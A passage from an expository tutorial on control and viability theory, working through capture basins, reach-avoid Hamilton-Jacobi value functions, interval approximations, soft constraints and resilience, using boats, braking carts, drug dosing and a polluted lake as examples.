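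We still have to show that no other set that passes the test contains a point outside the basin. Let D be such a set and x a point of D outside C. Since K is a repeller, every evolution from x leaves D in finite time. Take the one that stays in D longest. If its last state in D were outside C, some permitted velocity there would be tangent to D, and by the version of Nagumo's theorem for systems with controls, the evolution could have stayed in D a little longer. This contradicts our choice of evolution, so the last state is in C. The evolution therefore reaches the target without leaving D, and so without leaving K, which means x is in the capture basin.

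If a set passes the test, then all its points are therefore proven to be in the basin. The straight segment from (−30, 0) to the dock passes because the velocity (2, 0) points along it, so every point on the segment is in the basin.

The robot could stay in its capture basin for ever without going to cell 4, but the repeller condition means that the boat cannot stay above the weir for ever. So if the driver never lets the boat leave its basin before it reaches the dock, it must eventually reach the dock.

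### A motionless boat on still water

Suppose instead that the boat has no engine and sits on a still pond, so its only available velocity is zero. The boat reaches the dock only if it is already there, so the capture basin of C is C itself. But zero velocity is tangent to every set at every point of that set, so the largest closed set that passes the test is the whole pond, K.

The proof fails at the step that uses the longest stay in D, because here a stay has no end and so there is no last state to examine. In general, a set that passes the test may also contain starting states from which the system can stay in K \ C forever, so the test gives the viability kernel with target instead of the capture basin.

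This is the gap between the greatest and least fixed points in the robot's corridor. The tangent test is the continuous version of the rule that every state outside C must have a successor in the set.

A current of exactly 1 m/s causes a different problem. The boat can then hold still by pointing upstream, so K is no longer a repeller. Without the island, the boat can reach the dock from anywhere upstream, but the trip becomes very long when it starts almost level with the dock. A boat 20 m to the side needs at least 200 seconds if it starts 1 m upstream and at least 2,000 seconds if it starts 10 cm upstream. If it starts exactly level with the dock, it cannot get there. The capture basin is therefore missing part of its edge, so it is not closed and cannot be the largest closed set of any kind.

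### When only one set qualifies

Many sets pass the tangent test, and the capture basin is the largest of them. A second condition distinguishes it from the others. A set D is *backward invariant relative to K* if no evolution that stays in K enters D from outside D. This is the one-way property of the basin's edges. Under the same conditions on K, C and F as before, Aubin and Lesne state that Capt(K, C) is the only closed set between C and K that passes the tangent test and is backward invariant relative to K.

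The proof above shows that a set D that passes the tangent test contains no points outside the basin. If D is backward invariant, it contains every point of the basin, because a successful evolution ends in C, which is part of D, and we can trace it back through D to its start. For the river with the island, four closed sets meet or fail the two conditions as follows.

| Set D | Passes the tangent test | Backward invariant relative to K |
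|---|---|---|
| Segment from (−30, 0) to the dock | yes | no, boats can also arrive from the side |
| Capture basin | yes | yes |
| Capture basin with the doomed triangle added | no, it fails on the island's shore | yes |
| All of K | no, it also fails at the weir | yes |

Aubin's lecture notes give a simpler version in which K itself is backward invariant, meaning that evolutions traced back from K never leave it. If f is also Lipschitz (velocities at nearby states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states), we can check backward invariance with tangents too, by testing whether −f(x) belongs to T_D(x). The river without the island satisfies the condition on K, because going back in time takes the boat upstream, away from the weir. The condition fails with the island, because if we trace a boat just below it back in time, the path may run through the island. This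 is why the definition above considers only evolutions that stay in K.

Aubin and Lesne also recall a result of Aubin and Catté that does not need a repeller. The capture basin is the only set D between C and K for which

D = Capt(K, D) = Capt(D, C)

The first equation means that making the whole basin the target adds no starting points, and the second means that making the basin the limit removes none. On the pond, D = K satisfies the first but not the second, because a motionless boat elsewhere on the pond never reaches the dock. The second equation requires arrival at the target, which the tangent test alone cannot guarantee, but it is harder to check because it involves whole evolutions instead of velocities at single points.

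### Bracketing the basin with boxes

If the current varies from place to place, ruler and compass no longer suffice. Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin, in *Inner and Outer Approximation of Capture Basin Using Interval Analysis*, compute two sets for such a river, an inner one C⁻ and an outer one C⁺, with a guarantee that

C⁻ ⊂ Capt(K, C) ⊂ C⁺

In their example, the boat wants to land on an island, so the island is the target. It is a disc of radius 1 at the origin, in a stretch of river 16 units long and 8 wide. The boat's speed is at most 0.8, and at the point (x₁, x₂), at distance r from the origin, the current is

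( 1 + (x₂² − x₁²)/r⁴ , −2x₁x₂/r⁴ )

This is a stream of speed 1 that parts around the island. It slows to zero at the island's upstream and downstream ends and speeds up to 2 at its sides. Far from the island, the current is stronger than the boat, which can travel only within about 53° of the current's direction. Directly downstream of the island, the current's speed is 1 − 1/x₁², which is less than the boat's speed of 0.8 up to a distance of about 2.2 from the centre. Within that distance the boat can travel upstream to the island, so this basin, unlike the dock's wedge, includes some water downstream of the target.

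The method uses *interval analysis*, which calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. For example, if a lies between 10 and 20 and b between 40 and 50, then (1 − 0.01b)a lies between 5 and 12. Interval analysis can also compute a box that is certain to contain every position a boat could have after a given time. In the river with the constant current, if a boat starts with x between −30 and −29 and y between 0 and 1, then one second later x is between −29 and −26 and y is between −1 and 2, however the driver steers.

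The algorithm begins with an empty C⁻ and a C⁺ that covers all of K, and it applies four tests to each box of starting states:

- If the box lies inside the target, it joins C⁻.
- If the box lies outside K, the algorithm removes it from C⁺.
- If a single control takes every point of the box into C⁻ without leaving K, the box joins C⁻.
- If every control takes the box outside C⁺, and no evolution from it meets the target on the way, the algorithm removes it from C⁺.

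If none of the tests classifies the box, the algorithm cuts it in half and tests the halves, repeating this until the boxes reach a chosen minimum size. The boxes still unclassified lie in C⁺ but not in C⁻, and they contain the edge of the basin.

The last test needs the words "on the way" because the boat cannot stop. Delanoue, Jaulin and colleagues, in *Guaranteed Characterization of Capture Basins of Nonlinear State-Space Systems*, check only whether the box meets the target at the end of the time step. If a boat starts 1 m upstream of our dock and the step lasts two seconds, it ends the step at least 1 m below the dock, whatever the driver does. This test could therefore discard that start, even though the boat can easily reach the dock from there. A 2011 version by Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin, in *Capture Basin Approximation using Interval Analysis*, avoids this error by discarding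 a start only if the box misses the target throughout the step.

The algorithm also needs a target with some width. C⁻ grows from boxes that fit inside the target, and no box fits inside a single point, so C⁻ would stay empty for our dock. Replacing the point with a disc of radius 1 m would solve this and widen the wedge slightly.

The guarantee matters because, as Chapel and Deffuant note, several grid methods produce sets larger than the true basin. With two bounds, a driver knows that starting in C⁻ is safe, that starts outside C⁺ cannot succeed, and how much water remains in doubt. As with grids, the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables, here because of the repeated halving. Monnet and colleagues later extended the approach to viability kernels, with software for two-dimensional problems.

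## A cart braking at a dock: one value function for target and limits

Unlike the boat in the river, a cart on rails cannot change its velocity instantly, because it has momentum. Its state therefore has to include its speed.

Suppose a cart rolls along a dock towards a wall. The state is a pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the velocity towards the wall in m/s, which is negative if the cart is moving away. The control is the acceleration a towards the wall, which can be anything from −1 to 1 m/s², so d′ = −v and v′ = a. K contains the states with d ≥ 0, because a negative distance would put the cart beyond the wall and counts as a crash.

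### The braking curve

At full braking, a cart moving at v m/s takes v seconds to stop. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it travels v²/2 metres. From 8 m away, it can therefore stop in time at speeds up to 4 m/s. The viability kernel of K consists of the states with v ≤ √(2d).

Suppose the wall has a buffer that can absorb contact at up to 1 m/s. The target C contains the states with d = 0 and v between 0 and 1. Slowing from v to 1 m/s takes (v² − 1)/2 metres, so the fastest speed at 8 m rises to √17, or about 4.12 m/s. Slower carts can reach the target too, and a cart moving away can turn round and approach gently. The capture basin therefore consists of the states in K with v ≤ √(2d + 1). Full braking moves a cart along the boundary v = √(2d + 1), so at least one available velocity is tangent to the basin there, as the tangent test requires.

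A cart 8 m away and moving at 4.1 m/s is in the capture basin but not in the viability kernel. It touches the wall at 0.9 m/s, and the driver cannot stop it sooner. Such states are one reason Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, warn against solving the target and safety problems separately and intersecting the answers. The intersection would leave out every cart that can reach the buffer but cannot stop short of it.

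It can also include too much. A cart parked behind a closed gate can stay there forever, and could reach the wall by breaking through the gate. The cart therefore passes both tests, although it cannot reach the wall within its limits.

### One score for a whole evolution

The remedy is to score the target and the limits together. Let l be a function that is at most 0 on the target, and g a function that is at most 0 within the limits. An evolution that starts at x₀ and stops the count at time τ gets the score

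max{ l(x(τ)), max over s ∈ [0, τ] of g(x(s)) }

This score is the larger of l at time τ and the largest value of g up to then. It is at most 0 only if the system is in the target at time τ and has stayed within the limits until then. The *value function* V(x₀) is the lowest score that any choice of controls and stopping time can achieve. Fisac and colleagues prove, for games with a fixed final time, that the capture basin is the set where V ≤ 0.

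For the cart, we can take g = −d. The target needs some width, because a cart that touches the wall is at the very edge of K, so no score could fall below 0 and a small rounding error would make a success look like a failure. But any cart within 1 m of the wall and moving at no more than 1 m/s, in either direction, is already in the capture basin. Adding these states to the target does not change the basin, and it lets us use

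l = max{ d, |v| } − 1

This function is also negative for a slow cart beyond the wall, but g is positive there, so the cart still scores as a failure.

From 8 m and 4 m/s, the cart does best to brake fully. The best moment to evaluate l and g is when the cart is 0.27 m from the wall and moving at 0.73 m/s. Both are then −0.27, so V = −0.27. At any earlier moment l is higher because the cart is faster, and at any later moment g is higher because the cart is nearer the wall. From 8 m and √17 m/s, V is exactly 0. From 8 m and 5 m/s, V is 1.46, which means the cart could succeed if the wall were 1.46 m further back and the buffer could absorb contact at 2.46 m/s.

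The size of V, but not its sign, depends on the functions we choose and on the units, since this l compares metres with metres per second.

### Working backwards, one step at a time

Suppose the driver chooses an acceleration of −1, 0 or 1 m/s² once a second. The value then satisfies the recursion that Hsu and colleagues use:

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), best V among the successors of x } }

The inner minimum is the smaller of two values, one for stopping the count now and one for continuing. The outer maximum then replaces that result with g(x) if the present state is worse than anything that follows. Hsu and colleagues describe this as "overwriting", because a violation cancels any later success.

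With full braking, a cart at (2.5, 2) reaches (1, 1) after one second and (0.5, 0) after two. A cart at (2.5, 3) reaches the wall at 2 m/s and would be 1.5 m past it a second later. The table shows the calculation backwards along both routes.

| State (d, v) | g | l | Best next V | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (2.5, 2) | −2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
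| (−1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (2.5, 3) | −2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The cart at (−1.5, 1) would count as a success under l alone, since it is slow enough and not too far in front of the wall. The outer maximum raises the value to 1.5 because the cart has gone through the wall. The value of 1 at (2.5, 3) means the cart hits the wall 1 m/s too fast.

Checking the state only once a second can miss a collision. Under full braking, a cart that is 10 cm from the wall and moving toward it at 0.5 m/s would go 2.5 cm past the wall's position and be back at 10 cm by the next check.

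Like the robot's fixed-point equation, the recursion can have more than one solution. A cart parked 5.5 m from the wall can stay in the same state at the next step, so a value of −5.5 there satisfies the equation. This is the score for staying 5.5 m clear of the wall forever, and the solution with this value describes the viability kernel with target. If we start from V = max{l, g} and apply the recursion repeatedly, we get the solution for the capture basin.

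Hsu and colleagues remove the ambiguity with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step they take γ times the right-hand side of the recursion and add (1 − γ) times max{l, g}, as if the run had probability 1 − γ of ending at that moment. Parking at 5.5 m forever then scores 4.5, which is a failure. The new equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess, as reinforcement learning requires.

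Discounting makes the computed set smaller than the true one, because each extra step a cart needs is another chance to run out of time. With γ = 0.9, a cart at (5, 3) has a value of 0.17 and counts as a failure, although it can stop half a metre from the wall. With γ = 0.99, its value is −0.43, so it counts as a success. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted set never contains a state from which the system must fail, and that it approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

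### The continuous equation

In continuous time, let T be a deadline and V(x, t) the value of starting from x at time t. For the cart, the equation of Fisac and colleagues is

max{ min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V }, g − V } = 0

where H = min over a of ( −v ∂V/∂d + a ∂V/∂v )

At the deadline there is no time left to move, so V(x, T) = max{ l(x), g(x) }.

H is the *Hamiltonian*, the lowest rate at which the driver can make V change by moving the cart. An equation that links the time derivative of a value to such a best rate is a *Hamilton-Jacobi equation*. This one is a *variational inequality*, because different terms determine V in different regions:

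- The outer maximum requires V ≥ g everywhere. Where V = g, the present state is the worst moment of the best evolution.
- Where V is above g, the inner minimum must be 0, so V ≤ l. If V = l, the system cannot do better than to stop the count now.
- If V lies strictly between g and l, then ∂V/∂t + H = 0. V stays constant along the best evolution and rises along the others.

We can check this for the cart. Near the edge of the basin and away from the wall, the value is V = √(3 + v² − 2d) − 2, if the deadline is late enough not to matter. At 8 m and 4 m/s, ∂V/∂d is −0.58 and ∂V/∂v is 2.31. With acceleration a, the value changes by 4 × 0.58 + 2.31a, or 2.31(1 + a), per second. It stays constant at full braking (a = −1) and rises by 2.31 per second if the cart coasts (a = 0). The driver can coast for an eighth of a second before V reaches 0, and must then brake as hard as possible.

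V thus determines the controls as well as the basin. The driver should brake where ∂V/∂v is positive and accelerate where it is negative.

V can have corners, where these derivatives do not exist, so the theory works with *viscosity solutions*. At a corner, we replace the derivatives of V with those of smooth functions that touch its graph from above or below. Functions that touch from above must make the left-hand side of the equation at least 0, and functions that touch from below must make it at most 0. Fisac and colleagues prove that V is the only viscosity solution.

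The computation of V starts at the deadline and goes backwards in small time steps. Each step updates V with the Hamiltonian, takes the minimum with l, and then takes the maximum with g, as in the recursion.

### From coupled equations to moving targets

Early methods for hybrid systems used two coupled equations, one for reaching and one for avoiding. Later methods used one equation with an added constraint. According to Margellos and Lygeros, in the journal version of their paper (2011), the Hamiltonian was generally discontinuous in both approaches, which made the numerical results unreliable and meant there was no proof that the equations had the right solution. Their formulation puts g into the score instead of forbidding states outside K, so V and the Hamiltonian are both continuous.

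The formulation first requires the system to be in the target exactly at the deadline. To allow earlier arrival, it gives the controller an extra input between 0 and 1 that multiplies the rate at which the state changes. A system that reaches the target early can set this input to 0 and wait there. A real cart could not freeze in place while moving at 1 m/s, but the extra input is valid because a slowed system passes only through states that the original system also visits. Adding this input replaces H with min{0, H} in the equation.

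Freezing the vehicle fails if the target moves, because the target could later reach the frozen vehicle. We would have to freeze the target as well, which means making time part of the state and using a much larger grid. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by comparing V with l at every moment, using the term l − V. Their method handles moving targets, moving obstacles and changing dynamics with almost no additional computation.

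In one example from Fisac and colleagues, a vehicle with a speed of 0.5 must reach a square target moving down at 1.5 and avoid a smaller square obstacle moving down at 1. Directly below the obstacle is a triangle of starting positions from which the vehicle cannot get out of the way. Relative to the obstacle, the vehicle moves like a boat in a current twice as fast as the boat, so the triangle's sides are at 30° to the direction of motion, like those of the triangle upstream of the island. Fisac and colleagues worked out the exact basin by geometry and compared it with their computed one. The average error at the edge was about a tenth of the grid spacing, and the largest was about half of it.

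Disturbances enter through the Hamiltonian, which becomes a minimum over the controls of the maximum over the disturbances. The disturbance may depend on the control up to the present moment, but not on its future values. Suppose gusts can change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction. The driver can then count on only 0.8 m/s² of braking, and the fastest speed at 8 m falls from 4.12 to √13.8, or about 3.71 m/s. The size of the guaranteed set also depends on how the disturbance can change over time. Margellos and Lygeros show this for an underwater vehicle that has to reach a target among four obstacles. The set is largest if the current keeps a constant direction, smaller if the current can turn gradually, and smallest if it can switch direction instantly.

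*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) extends the equation to a task that the system can complete either by reaching the target by the deadline or by being in a second, terminal set at the deadline. In either case, the system must stay within the limits until then. Only the equation's condition at the deadline changes. If the terminal set is all of K, a cart parked at 5.5 m succeeds, and we get the viability kernel with target for a finite deadline. The paper's value functions have the opposite sign, so a positive value means success.

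### Adding a clock

We can find the shortest arrival time by adding a clock variable c to the state. Let c be the number of seconds left, with c′ = −1 and the additional limit c ≥ 0. The state (d, v, c) is in the new capture basin if the cart can reach the target within c seconds. The shortest arrival time from (d, v) is therefore the smallest c for which (d, v, c) is in this basin.

With the original target, contact at no more than 1 m/s, a cart at rest 8 m from the dock needs 4.83 seconds. It accelerates for 2.92 seconds and then brakes for 1.92. This start is therefore outside the basin if the time limit is 4.8 seconds, but inside it if the limit is 4.9.

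The clock also makes K a repeller, because it runs out whatever the driver does. We can therefore use the tangent test even though the cart can park.

The shortest time is awkward to compute directly because it can jump. From 8 m and √17 m/s, the cart reaches the target in 3.12 seconds. If it starts slightly faster, it cannot reach the target within the limits, so the shortest time is infinite. V changes only slightly between the two starts. *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (2022) therefore recommends computing V first and taking the shortest time to be the earliest deadline for which V ≤ 0. This method works even when the shortest time is discontinuous or there are obstacles.

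### Limits that may be broken briefly

Some limits are recommendations. For example, running a battery outside its recommended range of charge wears it out faster but does not destroy it immediately. Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish *hard* limits, which the system must never break, from *soft* limits, which it may break for at most Q seconds in total. The system must be back within the soft limits when it reaches the target.

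The cart's distance and speed do not show how long it has already exceeded a soft limit, so the state needs another variable, the remaining budget. This budget starts at Q, falls by one each second while the cart is outside the soft limits, and otherwise stays constant. If the recommended top speed were 3 m/s, a cart starting 8 m from the dock at 4 m/s would need a budget of one second, the time it takes to brake to 3 m/s.

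The score now has four parts: the worst violation of the hard limits so far, the soft-limit function at arrival, the time spent outside the soft limits minus the budget Q, and l at arrival. Mballo and colleagues prove that setting Q = 0 gives the ordinary reach-avoid set. Increasing the budget never shrinks the set, and a single computation covers all budgets.

The value function can jump because the budget abruptly starts to fall when the system crosses a soft limit. The paper replaces this abrupt switch with a steep ramp, to which the standard theory applies, and proves that the values converge to the true ones as the ramp gets steeper. It also shows how to correct for the error so that the approximate set contains no false successes.

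Their simpler example is a vehicle that must descend from a height of up to 18 m and touch down within one second at no more than 1 m/s. Its thrust can accelerate it by up to 60 m/s² up or down, and wind can add or subtract up to 10 m/s². The hard speed limit is 15 m/s and the recommended one is 10 m/s. A height of 0.7 m counts as touchdown, so a vehicle that never exceeds 10 m/s cannot succeed from above 10.7 m, whatever its thrust. Mballo and colleagues compute the set for budgets of 0, 0.06, 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, and it grows as the budget increases.

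The other example is a 60-tonne airliner that has lost its engines and cannot make a second attempt to land. It stalls below 61 m/s and must not exceed 83 m/s, and the recommended speed range stays 5 m/s inside each limit. It must touch down with a vertical speed of at most 0.91 m/s, in wind that can push it forwards or backwards. From above about 22 m, it can land safely only if it leaves the recommended range. Treating that range as a hard limit would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that no safe landing exists from those heights.

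A budget measured in time doesn't account for the size of a violation. One second at 10.1 m/s uses as much of the budget as one second at 14.9 m/s, although the faster speed presumably does more damage. Mballo and colleagues leave other measures of violation to future work.

### Limits that still apply after arrival

Operators often want a system to stay in its target after reaching it. Bouhmady, Serhani and Raissi (2025), in *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies*, model a manufacturer whose production and stock must stay between fixed bounds. In the short term, the firm uses prices and advertising to bring both into a desired range, and the starting states from which it can do so form a capture basin. In the long term, it also invests in quality and must keep production and stock in the desired range once they reach it.

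Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, solve the stricter problem that Fisac and colleagues set aside, in which the limits stay in force until a final time. With the signs used here, the solution has three steps:

1. Ignore the target and compute the value A of staying within the limits until the final time. This is the lowest achievable maximum of g.
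2. Replace l with max{l, A}, which shrinks the target to the states from which the system can go on respecting the limits.
3. Compute the ordinary reach-avoid value for the new target.

This is the value-function version of replacing C with C ∩ Viab(K), as we did for the robot. The smaller target excludes every state from which the cart cannot stop before the wall. With a late enough final time, the highest speed at 8 m therefore falls from 4.12 back to 4 m/s.

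Hirsch and colleagues apply the method to a simulated drug treatment. The state consists of the drug's concentration in the blood, its concentration in the kidneys and the patient's total exposure so far, which is the blood concentration added up over time. The control is the infusion rate. The exposure must reach a therapeutic threshold, and the concentration in the kidneys must stay below a toxic level. The rates at which the drug enters and leaves the kidneys are uncertain, and the method assumes the worst case.

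The ordinary reach-avoid controller gives the drug quickly. It completes its task by reaching the therapeutic threshold while the kidney concentration is still below the toxic level, but the concentration later exceeds that level. Stopping the infusion at the threshold does not prevent this, because the drug already in the blood still has to pass through the kidneys. Like the cart's momentum, the drug in the blood has unavoidable later effects that the current kidney concentration does not show.

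The controller for the stricter task reaches the therapeutic threshold and keeps the drug in the kidneys below the toxic level throughout the simulation. It first follows the combined value function, then switches to the controller from step 1, which only keeps the system within the limits. The model assumes a continuous infusion, so doctors would still have to convert it into a practical schedule of separate doses.

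## A polluted lake: capture basins compared with basins of attraction

Rain washes phosphorus from fertiliser and manure off farmland and into lakes, where it feeds algae. Lakes with little phosphorus are clear, or *oligotrophic*, and lakes with a lot of it are turbid, or *eutrophic*. Many lakes have switched suddenly from clear to turbid. Ecologists often describe the two conditions as attractors, each with its own basin of attraction, so we can use a lake to compare basins of attraction with capture basins in the same system.

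Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, uses a model with two state variables, the phosphorus in the water, P, and the yearly input from farming, L:

P′ = L − bP + P⁸/(1 + P⁸)

L′ = u, with −0.1 ≤ u ≤ 0.1

The lake loses phosphorus at the rate bP, and the last term is the rate at which the sediment releases phosphorus back into the water. This release is negligible below P = 0.5, rises steeply around P = 1 and then levels off. P and L are in scaled units, and time is in years. The control u is the rate at which a manager changes the input. Martin limits this rate because people need time to change their farming methods and equipment.

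### Two stable states for one input

Suppose first that b = 0.8 and that L stays at 0.2. The lake then has equilibria near P = 0.25, 1.10 and 1.43. The lowest is an attractor where the lake is clear, and the highest is an attractor where it is turbid. The middle one is unstable, so the slightest change in P sends the lake towards one of the other two. The clear state's basin of attraction therefore contains every P below 1.10, and the turbid state's contains every P above it.

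While L stays at 0.2, a lake at P = 1.2 is in the turbid state's basin of attraction, and P rises towards 1.43. If the manager cuts L to 0.1, which takes a year at the fastest permitted rate, and keeps it there, P rises to about 1.21 and then falls. It passes 0.5 after about 4.8 years and tends towards 0.125. The cut works because the turbid equilibrium exists only when L is above about 0.14. The lake at P = 1.2 is therefore also in the capture basin of the clear states.

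With b = 0.4, no permitted input restores the lake. At P = 1.2, the sediment releases 0.81 a year and the lake loses only 0.48, so P rises even without input from farms. Martin uses three values of b to represent three types of lake, and the table shows where P ends up in each if it starts at 1.2.

| Type of lake | b | L stays at 0.2 | L falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.75 |
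| Hysteretic | 0.8 | 1.43 | 0.125 |
| Reversible | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

"Hysteretic" means that the lake turns turbid at a higher L than the one at which it becomes clear again. With b = 0.8, the lake stays clear as L rises slowly, until L reaches about 0.51. It then turns turbid, and the manager must bring L below 0.14 to make it clear again.

### Clear water and farm income

Martin counts the water as clear if P is at most 0.5 and farming as profitable if L is at least 0.1. A legal maximum keeps L at or below 1. These limits make K a rectangle in the plane of L and P. The time horizon is 50 years.

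Some states in K are not viable. In the hysteretic lake at P = 0.5, phosphorus is still rising if L is above 0.396, so P is about to pass the limit. If the water is cleaner, L can start higher, because the manager has time to reduce it. But if L starts above about 0.62, P will pass 0.5 even if the water starts with no phosphorus. The edge of the viability kernel is the path along which L falls at the maximum rate and P just reaches 0.5, much like the cart's braking curve.

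If the manager could not change L, only the states with L up to 0.396 would be viable. Martin calls these states a *viability niche* and shows that the kernel grows beyond it as the manager is allowed to change L faster.

The limits can also be incompatible. In the irreversible lake, the lowest profitable input takes P to at least 0.25 in the long run. If clear water required P to be at most 0.2, the kernel would be empty.

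### The cost of getting back

If the lake starts outside the kernel, it will break a limit whatever the manager does. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021), which studies the same kind of lake, gives two options in this case: redefine the problem, or study the lake's *resilience*, its ability to recover.

The *resilience basin* is the set of states from which some choice of controls brings the system into the viability kernel, where it can then stay for good. It is a capture basin with a viability kernel as its target:

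Capt(X, Viab(K))

Here X contains all the states the system may pass through on its way to the kernel. It must be larger than K, because any state from which the system can reach the kernel without leaving K is already in the kernel. A system that starts in the resilience basin may therefore pass through states outside K, though doing so has a drawback.

Martin compares two ways of measuring this cost. The simpler one, the *time of crisis*, counts the years the lake spends outside K. In this version, the farmers refuse any loss, so a path on which L falls below 0.1 has an infinite cost. Martin proves that cutting L to 0.1 at the full rate and keeping it there then minimizes the cost.

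The other cost function allows losses. It is the sum of the years of turbid water, weighted by c₁, and the farmers' losses over time, weighted by c₂. The policy that minimizes this sum takes L below 0.1 for a while so that the lake clears sooner, then raises L again. Martin computes the costs for c₁ = 0.3 and c₂ = 17, and for c₁ = 1.5 and c₂ = 5. The cut in L is deeper with the second pair, which gives more weight to the lake.

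Accepting losses can also enlarge the resilience basin. For example, an irreversible lake with L = 0.1 and P = 0.88 never recovers if L stays at or above 0.1, because P keeps rising. If the manager instead cuts L to zero over a year, P starts falling within two months and the lake recovers.

Martin takes the worst sudden rise in P of size up to α and finds the lowest cost of recovering from it. The resilience of the state before the rise is one divided by this cost, so it is infinite when the cost is zero and zero when the cost is infinite.

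For example, suppose the hysteretic lake starts at L = 0.2 and P = 0.25, and the cost is the time of crisis. If P rises by up to 0.25, the lake stays in the kernel, so its resilience is infinite. If P rises by 0.95, to 1.2, the lake needs 4.8 years to recover, so its resilience is about 0.21. In the irreversible lake, the same rise reduces resilience to zero.

A disturbance can do harm even if the lake can recover from it, since 4.8 years of turbid water may ruin a fishery or a water supply. *Viability theory to formalize resilience and vulnerability* therefore measures vulnerability, the potential harm from losing a property, separately from resilience, and a property can be both resilient and vulnerable.

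### When the two basins coincide

A basin of attraction is defined for one rule for the input, such as "keep L at 0.2", while a capture basin allows for every permitted way of changing the input. They also differ in how the lake arrives. With L fixed at 0.2, a clear lake approaches P = 0.25 without ever reaching it, although it reaches any range around that value, such as 0.2 to 0.3, in finite time. A manager who can vary L can bring the lake to exactly P = 0.25 and L = 0.2 in finite time, for instance by taking L slightly too low and then raising it.

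For fixed dynamics, widening the target removes the difference completely. Let A be an attractor and B(A) its basin of attraction. Let N be any set inside B(A) that contains all states within some distance ε > 0 of A. If there are no limits on the way, so that X is the set of all states, then

B(A) = Capt(X, N)

To prove this, take a state x in B(A). The distance between its evolution and A tends to zero, so at some finite time it is less than ε. The evolution is then in N, so x is in the capture basin. Conversely, suppose the evolution from x reaches N at some time T. Since N lies inside B(A), the evolution then tends towards A, so x is in B(A).

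The choice of N affects the arrival times but not the basin, as long as N stays within B(A). For b = 0.8 and L fixed at 0.2, the targets "P at most 0.5" and "P between 0.2 and 0.3" have the same capture basin, which contains every P below 1.10. The target "P at most 1.3" is too large because it includes P = 1.2, and a lake starting there ends up turbid.

A similar result holds with limits. Let B_K(A) be the set of states from which the evolution tends towards A and never leaves K. If N lies inside B_K(A) and contains all states within ε of A, then

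B_K(A) = Capt(K, N)

The proof is the same, except that N now also guarantees that the system stays within the limits after it reaches N. Lying inside both K and B(A) is not enough to guarantee this. For example, a pendulum with friction may swing quickly through its lowest point and hit a wall on the far side. If N includes such fast swings, the pendulum reaches N within the limits but then violates them.

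Limits can make the basin much smaller. If L is fixed at 0.2 and P must never exceed 0.5, B_K(A) contains only values of P up to 0.5, although the clear state attracts every lake with P below 1.10.

Suppose nobody can act on the system, and K lies inside the basin of a stable attractor and is a neighbourhood of that attractor. The viability kernel of K can then serve as N, so the result also implies that the resilience basin is the basin of attraction. *Defining Resilience Mathematically* (Martin, Deffuant and Calabrese, 2011) shows this numerically for a model of a grazed savanna.

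Some control engineers use the term "region of attraction" for a capture basin. Korda, Henrion and Jones's *Controller design and region of attraction estimation for nonlinear dynamical systems* (2013) refers to the region of attraction "of a given target set" and lists "capture basin" among its keywords. *Convex computation of the region of attraction of polynomial control systems* (2012) uses the term in the same way. A reader who takes the term to mean an ordinary basin of attraction would wrongly assume that the dynamics are fixed.

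Korda and colleagues first compute a set that contains the true one. They extract a feedback rule from this calculation, then compute a set of starting states from which that rule succeeds. The rule is a polynomial, so it is continuous, meaning that a small change in the state causes only a small change in the control. Continuous rules have a limitation around obstacles that capture basins do not have.

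### A hole in the basin

Suppose a robot can stand still or move in any direction across a large floor at up to 1 m/s. The floor has a round pillar and a socket that the robot has to reach. The robot can get to the socket from anywhere outside the pillar, so the capture basin is the whole floor with a hole where the pillar stands. Unlike the boat at its dock, the robot can stop when it arrives.

Even so, no continuous feedback rule can make the socket *asymptotically stable* with this whole set as its basin of attraction. Asymptotic stability means that a robot starting near the socket stays near it and tends towards it.

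To see why, suppose such a rule existed and gave exactly one evolution from each start. Imagine a loop of robots around the pillar, all following the rule and able to pass through each other. Robots that start close together stay close together for any given length of time, so the loop never breaks. Each robot, together with those that start close enough to it, gets near the socket in finite time. Finitely many such groups cover the loop, and stability keeps the robots near the socket once they are there, so at some moment the whole loop is in a small area beside the pillar. But an unbroken loop around a pillar cannot get there without passing through the pillar, so no such rule exists.

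The argument is a special case of a theorem that *Stability and stabilization* attributes to the mathematician John Milnor. The basin of attraction of an asymptotically stable point must be *diffeomorphic* to Euclidean space, which means that a smooth, reversible deformation can turn it into the whole plane, or the whole space in higher dimensions. Such a deformation cannot remove a hole, so the basin cannot have one. The paper illustrates the problem with a dog that must go around an obstacle to reach a cat. Somewhere behind the obstacle, the dog's choice of direction must switch abruptly from left to right.

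Because a continuous rule cannot switch abruptly, there are some starting points from which the robot never reaches its target. According to *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023), if the obstacles are spheres, there is at least one *saddle point* for each obstacle, an equilibrium that attracts the robot from some directions and repels it in others. At best, then, a continuous rule brings the robot to the target from almost every starting point.

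The theorem depends on stability as well as on the hole. Suppose the floor is a ring-shaped track around the pillar, and every robot moves to the middle of the track while going round clockwise, slowing to a stop at the socket. This rule can be continuous, and it brings every robot to the socket. But a robot that starts just past the socket has to go all the way round, so the socket is not stable. If the target is instead a finishing line across the track that the robot only has to cross, "always go clockwise" works from every start without slowing down. A continuous rule can therefore get the robot to the target from every start, but the hole prevents it from also holding the robot stably at one point.

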